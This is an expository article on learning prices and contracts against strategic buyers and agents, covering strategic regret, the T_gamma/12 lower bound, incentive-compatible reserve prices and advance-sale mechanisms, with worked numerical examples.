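# Learning to price or contract against a buyer or agent who anticipates the learning

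## The repeated sale, the repeated contract, and why ordinary learning fails

In dynamic pricing against a strategic buyer, a problem in mathematical economics and learning theory, a seller repeatedly offers the same kind of item to the same buyer. She does not know what the item is worth to him, so she tries different prices and adjusts them according to which ones he accepts. Because the buyer knows this, he can turn down a price he would otherwise accept, hoping she will conclude that he values the item less and charge less from then on. A related problem arises when a client pays a worker by results and revises the pay as results come in, because the worker can hold back effort to make the task look harder than it is. Researchers study how much a seller or client must lose to such deception, and which pricing and payment rules keep the loss small.

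The problem took its present form in work on online advertising. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) starts from the ad exchange, a marketplace that sells advertising space as a web page loads. The exchange sends advertisers a description of the page and the user, along with a reserve price, the lowest price the page's owner will accept. The highest bidder wins if the bid meets the reserve, and pays the second-highest bid or the reserve, whichever is larger. According to *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions* (Kanoria and Nazerzadeh, 2020), repeated auctions like these sell a large fraction of online advertisements, and the reserve price is the auctioneer's main tool for raising revenue. Because advertisers can target precisely, they bid only for the users they want, and many auctions attract a single bidder, who faces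 the reserve as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The same advertiser may want thousands of these showings a day, which gives the page's owner plenty of data to learn from and the advertiser a strong motive to distort it.

### The repeated sale

The game lasts $T$ rounds. In round $t$ the buyer has a private value $v_t$ between 0 and 1, the most he would pay for the item. The seller, who cannot observe $v_t$, posts a price $p_t$, and the buyer accepts ($a_t = 1$) or rejects ($a_t = 0$). The seller's revenue for the round is $a_t p_t$ and the buyer's surplus is $a_t(v_t - p_t)$, so both are zero if he rejects.

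The theory has two main versions. In the simpler one, the buyer has the same value $v$ in every round. In the other, each $v_t$ is an independent draw from a distribution that the buyer knows and the seller does not. This fits advertising better, because some users are worth more to an advertiser than others. In both versions, the seller learns little from each round. If the buyer rejects a price of 0.6, she does not learn whether he would have accepted 0.5. Learning theorists call this a bandit problem, after the gambler who sees the payout of only the slot machine he plays.

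A myopic buyer accepts exactly when the price is at or below his value, so his answers truthfully reveal whether his value is at least the price. A forward-looking buyer also considers how today's answer will affect tomorrow's price, and may lie by rejecting a price below his value.

### The repeated contract

In the contract version, a principal hires an agent whose effort she cannot see. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a brand that pays a social media influencer for a post. The brand can count views or purchases, but it cannot measure how hard the influencer tried. The agent picks an action $i$ at cost $c_i$. Action $i$ leads to outcome $j$ with probability $q_{ij}$, and outcome $j$ gives the principal a reward $r_j$. She observes only the outcome, so the contract can set a payment $t_j \ge 0$ for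 each outcome $j$ but cannot base payment on the action.

Their running example has rewards of 0, 1 and 7. Doing nothing costs the agent nothing and always yields 0. Moderate effort costs 1 and yields 1 or 7 with equal probability. High effort costs 2 and yields 7 five times in six, otherwise 1. A reward of 1 is therefore more likely under moderate effort, but can also follow high effort. If the principal pays 0, 1 and 3 for rewards of 0, 1 and 7, the agent expects 2 − 1 = 1 from moderate effort and 8/3 − 2 = 2/3 from high effort, so he chooses moderate effort and the principal keeps 2 on average. Paying 3 for a reward of 7 and nothing otherwise induces high effort and earns her 3.5 on average, the most any contract can.

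A linear contract is simpler and pays the agent a fixed share $\beta$ of whatever value he produces. In the running example, the best linear contract earns the principal 3, somewhat less than the optimum. Because it is so simple, a linear contract also closely resembles a posted price. Zuo (2024), in *New Perspectives in Online Contract Design*, considers a task that either succeeds, with reward 1, or fails. The agent chooses the probability of success $a$ at cost $c(a)$, so under share $\beta$ he maximises $\beta a - c(a)$. The principal keeps $1-\beta$ of each success, and this cut acts as a price. The larger it is, the less often the agent succeeds, just as a higher price means fewer sales. Her expected profit is the cut times the success rate at that cut, and a seller's expected revenue is the price times the sale rate at that price. If the success rate varies with the cut in the same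 way that the sale rate varies with the price, the principal and the seller observe identical data and earn identical amounts. Zuo showed that each learning problem reduces to the other.

In both problems, a small error in one direction can also lose much more than the same error in the other. A price slightly too high loses the whole sale, while one slightly too low loses only the difference between the price and the buyer's value. When the agent has a finite list of actions, a share slightly too small can lead the agent to choose an action that takes less effort, while a share slightly too large costs only the excess. *Regret Minimization for Piecewise Linear Rewards* (2025) treats contracts and auctions together as learning problems with such jumps in reward.

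### Regret when each buyer comes once

The standard measure of a learner's performance is regret. Let $A_t(p) = 1$ if the buyer in round $t$ would have accepted price $p$ under the rule he was following, and 0 if not. The seller's regret is

$$\max_p \sum_{t=1}^{T} p\,A_t(p) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t p_t ,$$

the revenue of the best single price, chosen with hindsight, minus the revenue she actually earned. An algorithm is no-regret if this gap grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average loss per round goes to zero.

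Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton showed how small regret can be in *The Value of Knowing a Demand Curve* (2003). The citation for the paper's IEEE Computer Society Test of Time 2003 Award credits it with starting the study of learning from posted prices. In their model, a seller has an unlimited supply of a good such as a song and meets a sequence of buyers, each of whom wants at most one copy. Each buyer comes only once, so he has no later price to influence and may as well be truthful.

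Suppose first that all buyers share the value 0.8. The seller can find it by binary search, keeping an interval that must contain the value, initially 0 to 1, and posting the midpoint each time. A buyer accepts 0.5, so the value is at least 0.5. The next accepts 0.75. The next two refuse 0.875 and 0.8125, which leaves the interval from 0.75 to 0.8125. Every truthful answer halves the interval, and after 20 offers it is narrower than one millionth. If $T$ is a million, the seller can then post the lower end for all the remaining rounds and lose less than 1 in total. Each search offer adds at most 1 to regret, so regret grows only like $\log T$.

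Kleinberg and Leighton did better by making refusals rare. A refusal costs the seller the whole value, whereas an accepted price costs her only the amount by which it falls short of the value. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2014) describes the algorithm. The seller starts at the bottom of the interval and raises the price in equal increments until a buyer refuses. The value must lie within the last increment, which becomes the new interval. She then squares the increment for the next phase. After the first phase, an interval of width $w$ has increments of $w^2$. She makes at most $1/w$ offers in it and loses at most $w$ on each accepted offer, so she loses at most 1 on all the accepted offers together. The single refusal loses her at most 1 more. The widths shrink from 1 to 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and 1/65,536, so six phases are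 enough for a million rounds. The number of phases, and therefore the regret, grows like $\log\log T$. Kleinberg and Leighton also proved that no algorithm can improve on this order.

Values that differ from buyer to buyer make learning much slower, because a refusal may mean that the price is too high in general or only that this buyer had a low value. When the values are independent random draws, no algorithm can push regret below order $\sqrt{T}$, and Kleinberg and Leighton reached order $\sqrt{T\log T}$ under assumptions on the demand curve, as *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018) recounts. The main assumption is that expected revenue has a single, smoothly rounded peak. If a seller tries $K$ evenly spaced prices, the best of them is within about $1/K$ of the peak, and it loses only about $1/K^2$ per round because the curve is flat there. Finding the best of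 the $K$ prices loses about $K^2\log T$ in total. Choosing $K$ to balance the two losses gives regret of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$.

In the hardest of the three settings, an adversary picks the values, and the seller can assume only that the adversary does not react to her random choices. The revenue curve may then have no smooth peak, so a grid of $K$ prices can lose $T/K$ overall. A bandit algorithm choosing among the $K$ prices loses about $\sqrt{KT}$, and balancing the two losses gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, regret in the three settings is roughly 4, 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants and lower-order logarithms. Because prices and shares are equivalent, the $\sqrt{T}$ limit also applies to linear contracts. Contracts with a separate payment for each of $m$ outcomes are harder still, and *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts*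 (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong, 2026) derives regret of order $T^{m/(m+1)}$ for them.

### A buyer worth 0.8 who acts as if he were worth 0.1

These guarantees all assume that nobody gains by lying. Suppose instead that a single buyer with value 0.8 returns in every round and chooses to accept only prices up to 0.1.

Against binary search the buyer refuses 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, accepts 0.0625 and 0.09375, and keeps answering as if his value were 0.1. After 20 offers the seller is confident that the buyer's value is just under 0.1 and posts that price from then on. Over a million rounds the buyer collects a surplus of nearly 700,000, whereas truthful answers would have earned him about 1. Mohri and Muñoz Medina call binary search "too aggressive" for such a buyer, since a single refusal caps every later price.

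More cautious learning does not help. Suppose the seller chooses among ten prices, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, using EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm that picks options at random and shifts probability towards those that have earned more. Against this buyer, the price 0.1 always earns 0.1 and every other price earns nothing, so the best fixed price in hindsight is 0.1, which earns 100,000 over a million rounds. EXP3's expected regret over $T$ rounds with $k$ options is provably at most $\sqrt{7Tk\log k}$, a bound quoted in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012). With ten prices and a million rounds, the bound is about 12,700, or a little over 0.01 per round, so by the usual standard the seller has learned well.

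Yet a truthful buyer with value 0.8 would have paid 0.8 every time, for a total of 800,000. The seller never receives more than 0.1 in any round, so she falls short by at least 0.7 per round, or 700,000 in total. The per-round loss does not shrink as $T$ grows, even though the no-regret guarantee holds throughout. Amin and colleagues, who built the original version of this example, add that the smaller the learner's ordinary regret, the sooner the price falls to the level the buyer is aiming for.

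Ordinary regret is a poor measure here because it takes the buyer's refusals as given. In hindsight, a price of 0.8 would have earned nothing, because he would have refused it.

Arora and colleagues had already found a related flaw in ordinary regret. When an opponent reacts to the learner's past choices, the formula swaps in a different action for each round while the opponent goes on reacting to what the learner really did, a situation that cannot occur. Their remedy, policy regret, replays the whole game. If $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ is the learner's loss in round $t$ after choosing $x_1,\dots,x_t$, and $X_1,\dots,X_t$ are the choices she actually made, then policy regret against constant actions is

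$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right] - \min_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

Policy regret accounts for how the opponent would have responded to the alternative sequence of actions. An opponent with unlimited memory can punish one particular opening move for ever, and Arora and colleagues used this to prove that no bandit algorithm keeps policy regret below order $T$ against every opponent. If the opponent remembers only a fixed number of recent moves, a learner can keep policy regret below order $T$ by repeating each action for a block of rounds long enough that the opponent no longer remembers earlier actions.

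Policy regret does not detect the pretending buyer, whose rule needs no memory. He accepts any price at or below 0.1 and refuses any higher one. If the game is replayed with a price of 0.8 in every round, he refuses a million times. Policy regret therefore equals ordinary regret here, at most about 12,700, and leaves out the missing 700,000. Amin and colleagues and Mohri and Muñoz Medina both reject policy regret because it varies the prices but keeps the buyer's rule fixed, even though he adopted that rule only because the prices would respond to it. Had the seller committed to 0.79 for all million rounds, each refusal would have cost the buyer 0.01 and gained him nothing.

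### Strategic regret

Amin and colleagues therefore changed the comparison. Strategic regret measures the seller's revenue against what the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer. For a buyer with a fixed value $v$ facing algorithm $\mathcal{A}$, it is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{A}, v) = Tv - \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t p_t ,$$

where the answers $a_t$ are those of a buyer who has worked out his best strategy against $\mathcal{A}$. In the example this comes to at least 700,000.

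If the values come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, let $p^*$ be the price that maximises $p\cdot\Pr[v \ge p]$, the expected revenue from a truthful buyer in one round. Then

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{A}, \mathcal{D}, T) = T p^* \Pr[v \ge p^*] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t p_t\right].$$

For instance, if values are uniform between 0 and 1, $p^*$ is 1/2, the buyer accepts half the time, and the benchmark is $T/4$. The items are worth $T/2$ to him on average, so a seller with no strategic regret still leaves him a good deal of surplus. An algorithm is no-regret in the strategic sense if its regret grows more slowly than $T$ for the worst value or the worst distribution. The buyer himself is assumed to maximize his own surplus, and he won't reject a good price just to hurt the seller, so he is a milder opponent than the adversaries in bandit theory.

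For a fixed value, the benchmark $Tv$ is also a ceiling on revenue, even though a seller can sometimes induce a buyer to pay more than the item is worth to him in a single round, for example by promising free items forever to anyone who once accepts a price of 1. Amin and colleagues proved that if the buyer never gives later rounds more weight than earlier ones, his unweighted surplus is at least as large as his weighted surplus. His weighted surplus is at least zero because he can always refuse everything. His total payments therefore cannot exceed the value of what he receives, which is at most $Tv$.

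This depends on the buyer being free to refuse in every round. Zuo (2026) recalls in *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* that, without this freedom, a patient seller could pay an impatient buyer 1 in the first round and require a far larger repayment in the last. Both would agree to the contract, and the seller's gain would have no limit.

### Impatience, and a rule announced in advance

The weights on later rounds are what give the seller a chance. Amin and colleagues multiply the buyer's surplus in round $t$ by a discount weight $\gamma_t$, so that he maximises the expected value of

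$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma_t\, a_t (v_t - p_t), \qquad \text{usually with } \gamma_t = \gamma^{t-1}.$$

The seller does not discount future revenue. The reasoning again comes from advertising, where sellers will wait for revenue far longer than buyers will wait for goods. An advertiser who wants to reach someone who looked at shoes yesterday has little use for that person's attention next month, and a film's distributor has almost no use for ad space long after the release. The assumption suits perishable opportunities like these better than it would suit a factory that orders the same steel every month.

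The sum of the weights, $T_\gamma = \sum_t \gamma_t$, is the buyer's effective horizon. With $\gamma_t = \gamma^{t-1}$ it equals $(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$. Over a long game it is about 10 rounds for $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$, and with no discounting it is the full $T$. The effective horizon limits the gain from any lie, since a buyer with value $v$ can collect at most $vT_\gamma$ in discounted surplus.

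In the earlier binary search example, the buyer values the good at 0.8 but pretends to value it at 0.1. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the pretence earns him a discounted surplus of about 3.3, while truthful answers earn about 0.36. So an effective horizon of 10 rounds in a game of a million is enough to make lying worthwhile against a careless seller. At $\gamma = 0.2$ the same pretence earns about 0.007 and truthful answers about 0.31, because he loses more surplus by refusing the first three prices than he gains from the low prices that follow. A seller can hope to make lying unprofitable only if the buyer is impatient enough, and Amin and colleagues proved that no algorithm is no-regret if the buyer does not discount at all.

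These definitions also assume that the seller announces her algorithm before the first round and then follows it. Announcement is the usual convention in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to design market rules, and Mohri and Muñoz Medina say it matches practice on ad exchanges. It gives the buyer a well-defined best strategy to compute. It also means that a guarantee does not depend on keeping the algorithm secret, which would be hard when the buyer has thousands of rounds to work out how the prices move. The benchmark also depends on announcement, since a buyer answers a constant price truthfully only if he believes that it will stay constant. The seller must therefore be able to commit, meaning that she can be held to the rule she announced. If she is free to raise her price once she has learned the buyer's value, the game is different.

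Zuo's work on contracts carries the whole arrangement over. The principal announces how each round's share $\beta_t$ will depend on past shares and outcomes, and the agent chooses his efforts to maximise his discounted pay net of cost. Let $u(\beta)$ be the principal's expected profit when the agent responds truthfully to share $\beta$, and $y_t$ the output in round $t$. Strategic regret is then

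$$\max_{\beta}\; T\,u(\beta) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} (1-\beta_t)\, y_t\right].$$

An agent can also mislead the principal, by underperforming when the pay is low so that she raises it. Suppose success is worth 1 and an agent who succeeds with probability $a$ bears a cost of $a^2/2$. Offered a share $\beta$, he truthfully chooses $a = \beta$, and the principal does best with a share of 1/2, which earns her 0.25 per round and him 0.125. Suppose instead that he makes no effort when the share is below 0.9 and otherwise responds truthfully. A no-regret principal learns to offer 0.9. She then earns 0.09 per round with almost no ordinary regret, and he earns 0.405.

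The principal is worse off than the seller in one respect, because the seller sees every refusal but the principal does not see the agent's effort. In the running example with three outcomes, a reward of 1 may come from moderate effort or from high effort and bad luck, and the principal cannot tell which from a single round.

Collina, Gupta and Roth (2024), in *Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents*, study a principal who chooses among several forward-looking agents in each round. Their benchmark is a world in which the principal had guaranteed the best agent a contract for all $T$ rounds. It also has to allow for changed behaviour, because that agent, sure of the work, would have chosen different actions from the ones she observed.

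## How the buyer's patience limits the seller

In the binary search example, a buyer with an effective horizon of ten rounds already gained by lying. A careful seller can do much better than that one, but she cannot avoid loss altogether. Amin and colleagues proved that for every seller algorithm there is a buyer against whom strategic regret is at least

$$\frac{T_\gamma}{12}.$$

The theorem holds for any algorithm, including randomised ones, and for any positive discount weights that never increase from one round to the next. The buyer who causes the loss has the same value in every round, so the loss does not come from noisy values.

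### The proof

The proof reduces the repeated game to a single sale, then shows that a seller who does not know the buyer's value must lose money on that sale.

Any seller's algorithm for the repeated game yields a one-shot sale that is incentive compatible, meaning that no buyer gains by misstating his value. In this sale, the buyer states a value $b$. The seller picks a round $t$ with probability $\gamma_t/T_\gamma$ and uses the price and the buyer's answer that occur in that round of the repeated game when a buyer with value $b$ plays his best strategy against the algorithm. A buyer whose real value is $v$ then expects a surplus of $1/T_\gamma$ times the discounted total he would collect in the repeated game by imitating a buyer with value $b$. Imitation cannot beat his own best strategy there, so he does best to state $v$. He also expects no loss from taking part, because he could refuse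 every offer in the repeated game.

Any one-shot sale with these two properties loses at least 1/12 on some buyer. Suppose a buyer with value 1/4 gets the item with probability $x$ and pays $R$ on average. Since he does not expect a loss, $R \le x/4$. If the seller loses less than 1/12 on him, then $R$ exceeds 1/4 − 1/12 = 1/6, so $x$ exceeds 2/3. A buyer with value 1/2 could claim to be worth 1/4, and his surplus would be $x/2 - R$, which is at least $x/4$ and so more than 1/6. Telling the truth must give him at least that much surplus, which the seller cannot collect, so she loses more than 1/6 on him.

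It remains to go back from the single sale to the repeated game. Multiplied by $T_\gamma$, the one-shot loss is the seller's regret with each round weighted by $\gamma_t$. Her actual regret gives every round full weight, and it exceeds the weighted version by

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-\gamma_t)(v-a_tp_t)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-\gamma_t)\,a_t(v-p_t)\right].$$

The right-hand side is the buyer's unweighted surplus minus his weighted surplus. This difference is never negative. At every point in the game, his expected surplus from the remaining rounds is at least zero, because otherwise he would stop buying, so giving those rounds more weight cannot lower the total. Regret is therefore at least $T_\gamma$ times the one-shot loss, which proves the theorem.

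Amin and colleagues state the one-shot lemma with a constant of 1/10, but their proof gives 1/12, the constant in the theorem. They call the lemma loose, and a short calculation improves the constant to $1/e$, about 0.37. Suppose the buyer's value lies between $1/e$ and 1 and is at least $p$ with probability $1/(ep)$ for every price $p$ in that range. Then every such price earns $1/e$ on average. By a result of Roger Myerson, no one-shot selling method earns more than the best posted price, so the seller gets at most $1/e$ from a buyer whose average value is $2/e$. Her average loss is therefore at least $1/e$, so her loss must be at least $1/e$ for some value. The lower bound on regret becomes $T_\gamma/e$.

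Against a buyer who does not discount, the lowest worst-case regret a seller can guarantee over $T$ rounds is $T/e$. She can achieve this by drawing a fresh price each round from the density $1/p$ on the interval from $1/e$ to 1, whatever the buyer did before. He answers truthfully because his answers do not affect later prices. If his value $v$ is at least $1/e$, she earns $v - 1/e$ per round on average, so her regret is $1/e$ per round. If $v$ is lower, she earns nothing and her regret is $v$ per round, which is less than $1/e$. Using his past answers cannot improve this worst-case guarantee.

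A seller can soon learn a great deal about a patient buyer without being able to profit from it. Amin and colleagues show this for a buyer whose values vary. When prices are random, his truthful answers give the seller a good estimate of the whole distribution of his values, but once her prices respond to his answers, he changes them.

### Why a fixed discount factor still allows low regret

In a game of a million rounds, the bound depends on the discount factor as follows.

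| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon $T_\gamma$ | $T_\gamma/12$ | $T_\gamma/e$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 8.3 | 37 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 830 | 3,700 |
| 0.999999 | 632,000 | 52,700 | 232,500 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 83,300 | 367,900 |

For a fixed γ below 1, $T_\gamma$ never exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$. At γ = 0.99 the theorem's lower bound on total regret is about 8, whether the game lasts ten thousand rounds or ten billion, so the bound allows regret per round to go to zero. Without discounting the bound is $T/12$, which makes no-regret learning impossible. A lower bound does not show that regret this low is achievable, but for a buyer with a fixed value and a fixed γ, some algorithms have regret that grows only like $\log\log T$, as the next section explains.

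Whether the per-round discount factor $\gamma$ can be treated as fixed depends on why $T$ is large. If an advertiser takes part in 1,000 auctions a day and gives surplus a month away half the weight of surplus today, then $\gamma$ is about 0.99998 and the effective horizon $T_\gamma$ is about 43,000 rounds. Over a year of 365,000 rounds, the bound $T_\gamma/12$ is about 3,600, or 0.01 per round, and the sharper constant raises it to 0.04 per round. If the exchange runs ten times as many auctions a day, $T$ and $T_\gamma$ both grow tenfold and the loss per round does not change. Regret per round therefore vanishes if the relationship lasts for more years, but not if auctions only become more frequent.

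The theorem concerns a single buyer who knows from the start what every future item is worth to him, and whose answers are the seller's only evidence. If the buyer faces rival bidders, or learns his values only over time, the seller may lose less, even when the buyer is fully patient.

### Setting a bidder's reserve from his rivals' bids

Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Learning of Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, also assume patient buyers but add competition. Several bidders take part in a second-price auction every round, and nobody discounts future payoffs. Each bidder's value in each round is drawn independently from a distribution that the bidders know and the seller does not. The seller announces in advance how past bids will determine the reserve price.

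A rule close to common practice pools all recent bids and sets the single reserve that would have earned the most on them. With two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, the best reserve is 1/2. But one bidder can do better than bidding truthfully if he bids 0.378 whenever his value lies between 0.378 and 2/3. These bids pull the reserve down to 0.378. His average surplus rises from 0.083 to 0.109 per round, and the seller's revenue falls from 0.417 to 0.383. An auction with no reserve earns 0.333, so the seller loses more than 40 per cent of the revenue the reserve had added. With a single bidder, the same rule lets him push the reserve, and the seller's revenue, as close to zero as he likes.

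Their remedy gives each bidder a personal reserve calculated only from the other bidders' past bids. If $\hat F_{-i}$ is the distribution of those bids, bidder $i$'s reserve is the price $r$ that maximises $r(1-\hat F_{-i}(r))$, so he cannot lower it by bidding low.

A bidder might still gain by bidding high to raise his rivals' reserves and drive them out. Suppose there are two bidders with uniform values, and the seller first removes anyone who bids below his own reserve, then sells to the highest bidder left. One bidder could then bid 1 whenever his value is above 1/2. This drives the other's reserve up to 1 and leaves him without a competitor, so his surplus rises by half, from 1/12 to 1/8 per round. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh prevent this by selling only to the highest bidder overall. If that bidder misses his own reserve, the item goes unsold. A rival's reserve then matters only in rounds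 where the rival bids highest, so a bidder gains nothing by raising it.

Under this rule, truthful bidding is an equilibrium. If the seller uses the last $W$ rounds of bids, with $W$ of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$, she earns at least a $1-\varepsilon$ share of the revenue of the optimal static auction, the best auction she could run each round if she knew the distribution. The proof assumes a monotone hazard rate, which uniform, normal and exponential distributions have but heavy-tailed ones do not.

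Golrezaei, Javanmard and Mirrokni (2020), in *Dynamic Incentive-aware Learning*, describe this guarantee as linear regret, since the seller loses a fixed share of revenue, and say that sublinear regret is impossible when buyers do not discount. They cite a theorem by Amin and colleagues about a single buyer, and the impossibility does not hold when buyers compete. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh also show in their published paper that if the seller uses all past bids, the total loss over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms. When values are exponentially distributed, their rule loses almost $T^{1/3}$ or more.

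The method depends on the bidders being alike, because a bidder with unusually high values faces a reserve learned from bidders with lower values. The loss is small when the bidders differ only slightly, and in general it grows with the square of the difference. If one bidder's values are uniform between 0 and 1 and the other's between 0.1 and 1.1, the seller loses 0.54 per cent of the optimal revenue. If the second range starts at 0.3, she loses 3.9 per cent.

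Bidders also sometimes have little incentive to be truthful. A bidder whose value is below his reserve loses nothing by bidding less, and those low bids would mislead the seller about his rivals' reserves. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh suggest setting all reserves to zero in a small random fraction of rounds, which makes every untruthful bid risky and costs at most that fraction of revenue. More fundamentally, truthful bidding is a best response only if the others are truthful too, so the theorem does not rule out bidders agreeing to shade their bids together. And a seller with a single bidder has no rivals' bids to learn from, even though single-bidder auctions made the reserve so important in online advertising.

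Kanoria and Nazerzadeh also studied bidders whose values stay the same in every round. If the seller knows the distribution of values and it satisfies a standard regularity condition, a constant reserve is optimal and she gains nothing from past bids. If instead the item is one of two types, high or low, and only the bidders know which, she can start with a low reserve and raise it permanently once any bid passes a threshold. When the two types are far enough apart and bidders compete, truthful bidding is approximately optimal for them. In numerical examples, this rule earned up to 23 per cent more than the best constant reserve.

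### Payment in advance

A seller can also earn more than the best fixed price from a single buyer if the buyer's values are fresh draws that he does not know in advance. Ashlagi, Daskalakis and Haghpanah (2016), in *Sequential Mechanisms with ex-post Participation Guarantees*, give the example of an executive who may have to fly to a client next week. Neither she nor the airline knows yet what the flight will be worth to her, but both know the distribution. The airline can offer next week's seat today for $\mathbb{E}[v]$, its average value to her. If she is risk-neutral, she accepts, and the airline collects the whole expected surplus.

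For values uniform between 0 and 1, the best fixed price is 1/2, which earns the seller 1/4 per round. If instead she sells access to all $T$ future items for a fee slightly below $T/2$, a patient buyer accepts, and she earns nearly 1/2 per round. Her strategic regret is then negative, about $-T/4$, because regret is measured only against the best fixed price.

The buyer's risk is small when there are many rounds. Over 1,000 rounds his total value averages 500 with a standard deviation of about 9. A fee of 470 leaves him worse off less than one time in a thousand and still earns the seller 0.47 per round.

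This does not contradict the lower bound, which applies when the buyer knows his value from the start. If a single uniform draw fixes his value for all rounds, he accepts the same fee of $T/2$ only when that value is above 1/2. The seller then earns $T/4$ on average, no more than from a fixed price. Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart (2025) make the same distinction in *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication*. The seller can extract almost all of the buyer's total value when he draws a new value each round, because the total is then nearly predictable, but not when one value persists.

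A patient buyer is better for a seller who sells items in advance. At γ = 0.99, a buyer would pay no more than about 50 up front for a million future items, because that is their discounted value to him, while a fixed price of 1/2 would earn 250,000. She does better to sell each item only one round ahead, because the next round's item is worth 0.495 to him now and she can charge almost that in every round.

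In *Robust Repeated Auctions under Heterogeneous Buyer Behavior*, Agrawal, Daskalakis and colleagues (2018) note that advance sales also require the buyer to believe that he understands the seller's rule and its consequences many rounds ahead, that the relationship will last, and that the seller will keep her word. They add that advertisers often do not trust exchanges to run the auction they announce. The seller must also know the average value in advance.

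Their own mechanism avoids the large initial payment by keeping a record of the buyer's bids. While the average of his accepted bids stays at or above $(1-\varepsilon)\mu$, where $\mu$ is his average value, he wins every item and pays what he bids. If the average drops below that level, he wins only with a small probability $\rho$, and only if he bids at least the best fixed price. One such win restores the original terms.

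With uniform values again and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the required average is 0.45, and the mechanism allows $\rho$ up to $\varepsilon/(2-\varepsilon)$, about 0.053. A buyer in good standing can bid 0.45 every round and keep an average surplus of 0.05 per round. If he loses good standing, he gets at most 0.053 × 0.5, or about 0.026. So he keeps paying 0.45 even in rounds when the item is worth 0.1 to him. The guarantee of $(1-\varepsilon)\mu$ per round holds for any buyer who looks at least one round ahead.

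A myopic buyer and his seller both do badly under the same rule. The buyer bids 0 while in good standing, immediately loses that standing, and then waits to win by chance. The mechanism guarantees only a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of the revenue from the best fixed price, here 0.0125 per round instead of 0.25. Agrawal and colleagues prove that any mechanism that never charges a buyer who bids zero must face some such trade-off. *Dynamic First Price Auctions Robust to Heterogeneous Buyers* (2019) studies the same question for several buyers in an unknown mixture of types.

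### Linking rounds without ever charging more than the item is worth

Both the fee and the record-keeping rule can leave the buyer paying more than an item turns out to be worth. Ashlagi and colleagues forbid this by requiring that the buyer's surplus be at least zero in every round. They cite consumer protection law as a practical reason. A 2011 European Union law lets online shoppers return goods for free, so a disappointed buyer can undo the purchase.

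The seller can still earn more than the best fixed price in each round would bring, as an example credited to Papadimitriou and co-authors shows. The first item's value is at least $p$ with probability $1/p$ for any price $p$ from 1 to 20, and the second item's value follows the same rule up to $e^{20}$, about 485 million. Every price in either range earns 1 on average, so separate sales earn 2 in total. Now let the buyer name a bid $b$ for the first item. He gets it for $b$, and he gets the second item free with probability $b/21$. The second item is worth 21 to him on average, so each extra unit he pays today returns one unit in expectation later. He therefore loses nothing by bidding his full value, and the seller collects the average value of the first item, $1 + \ln 20$, or about 4. Raising the limits makes the ratio of this revenue to that from separate sales arbitrarily large, although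 this requires extremely skewed distributions.

In every round except possibly the last, the optimal mechanism in Ashlagi and colleagues' model charges the buyer the full value he reports for what he gets, and compensates him with better terms in later rounds. It needs to store only one number about the past. A simpler version guarantees at least half the optimal revenue by choosing at random between posting the best fixed price in every round and allocating with a probability that depends only on earlier reports. The stored information must accumulate over the rounds, because in an infinite game with discounting, a stationary mechanism that uses only the current and previous reports earns no more than the best fixed price.

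How much the protection costs the seller depends on how far ahead the buyer looks, because he will pay for future favours only if he can foresee them. According to Agrawal and colleagues, Balseiro and co-authors showed that the seller can still earn almost the entire surplus from a buyer who plans over the whole horizon. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, when the buyer looks only $k$ rounds ahead, some distributions with a large mean $\mu$ limit the seller to at most $\log(k\mu)+1$ per round.

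### Learning the distribution at the same time

The mechanisms that link rounds for a single buyer all require the seller to know the distribution of the buyer's values, or at least its average, but a seller who is still learning knows neither. With several similar bidders, she can estimate the distribution for each one from the others' bids, as before. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh propose a first phase of $N$ ordinary second-price auctions. In each later round, every bidder pays an entrance fee calculated from the others' first-phase bids. With two bidders whose values are uniform, each fee would be close to 1/6. The auction itself earns 1/3, so the total would be close to 2/3, which is the average of the higher of the two values. The best static auction earns 0.417.

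A bidder could bid high in the first phase to raise his rivals' fees and keep them away. To counter this, the seller replaces an absent bidder's bid with one of that bidder's old bids, and if the old bid is the highest, nobody gets the item. Truthful bidding is then only an approximate best response, because a bidder can gain at most order $\sqrt{\log N/N}$ per round by deviating. The seller's revenue in the second phase falls short of the full surplus by the same order.

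With one buyer, the seller has to learn from the person she is charging. Deng, Lahaie and Mirrokni (2019), in *A Robust Non-Clairvoyant Dynamic Mechanism for Contextual Auctions*, consider a seller who gradually learns how a buyer's value depends on each item's features. They build on bank-account mechanisms, which keep a single balance of the buyer's accumulated surplus and use it to determine what the seller may charge him in later rounds. Their version is non-clairvoyant, so it does not need the distributions of future values, and it tolerates both estimation errors and the buyer's lies.

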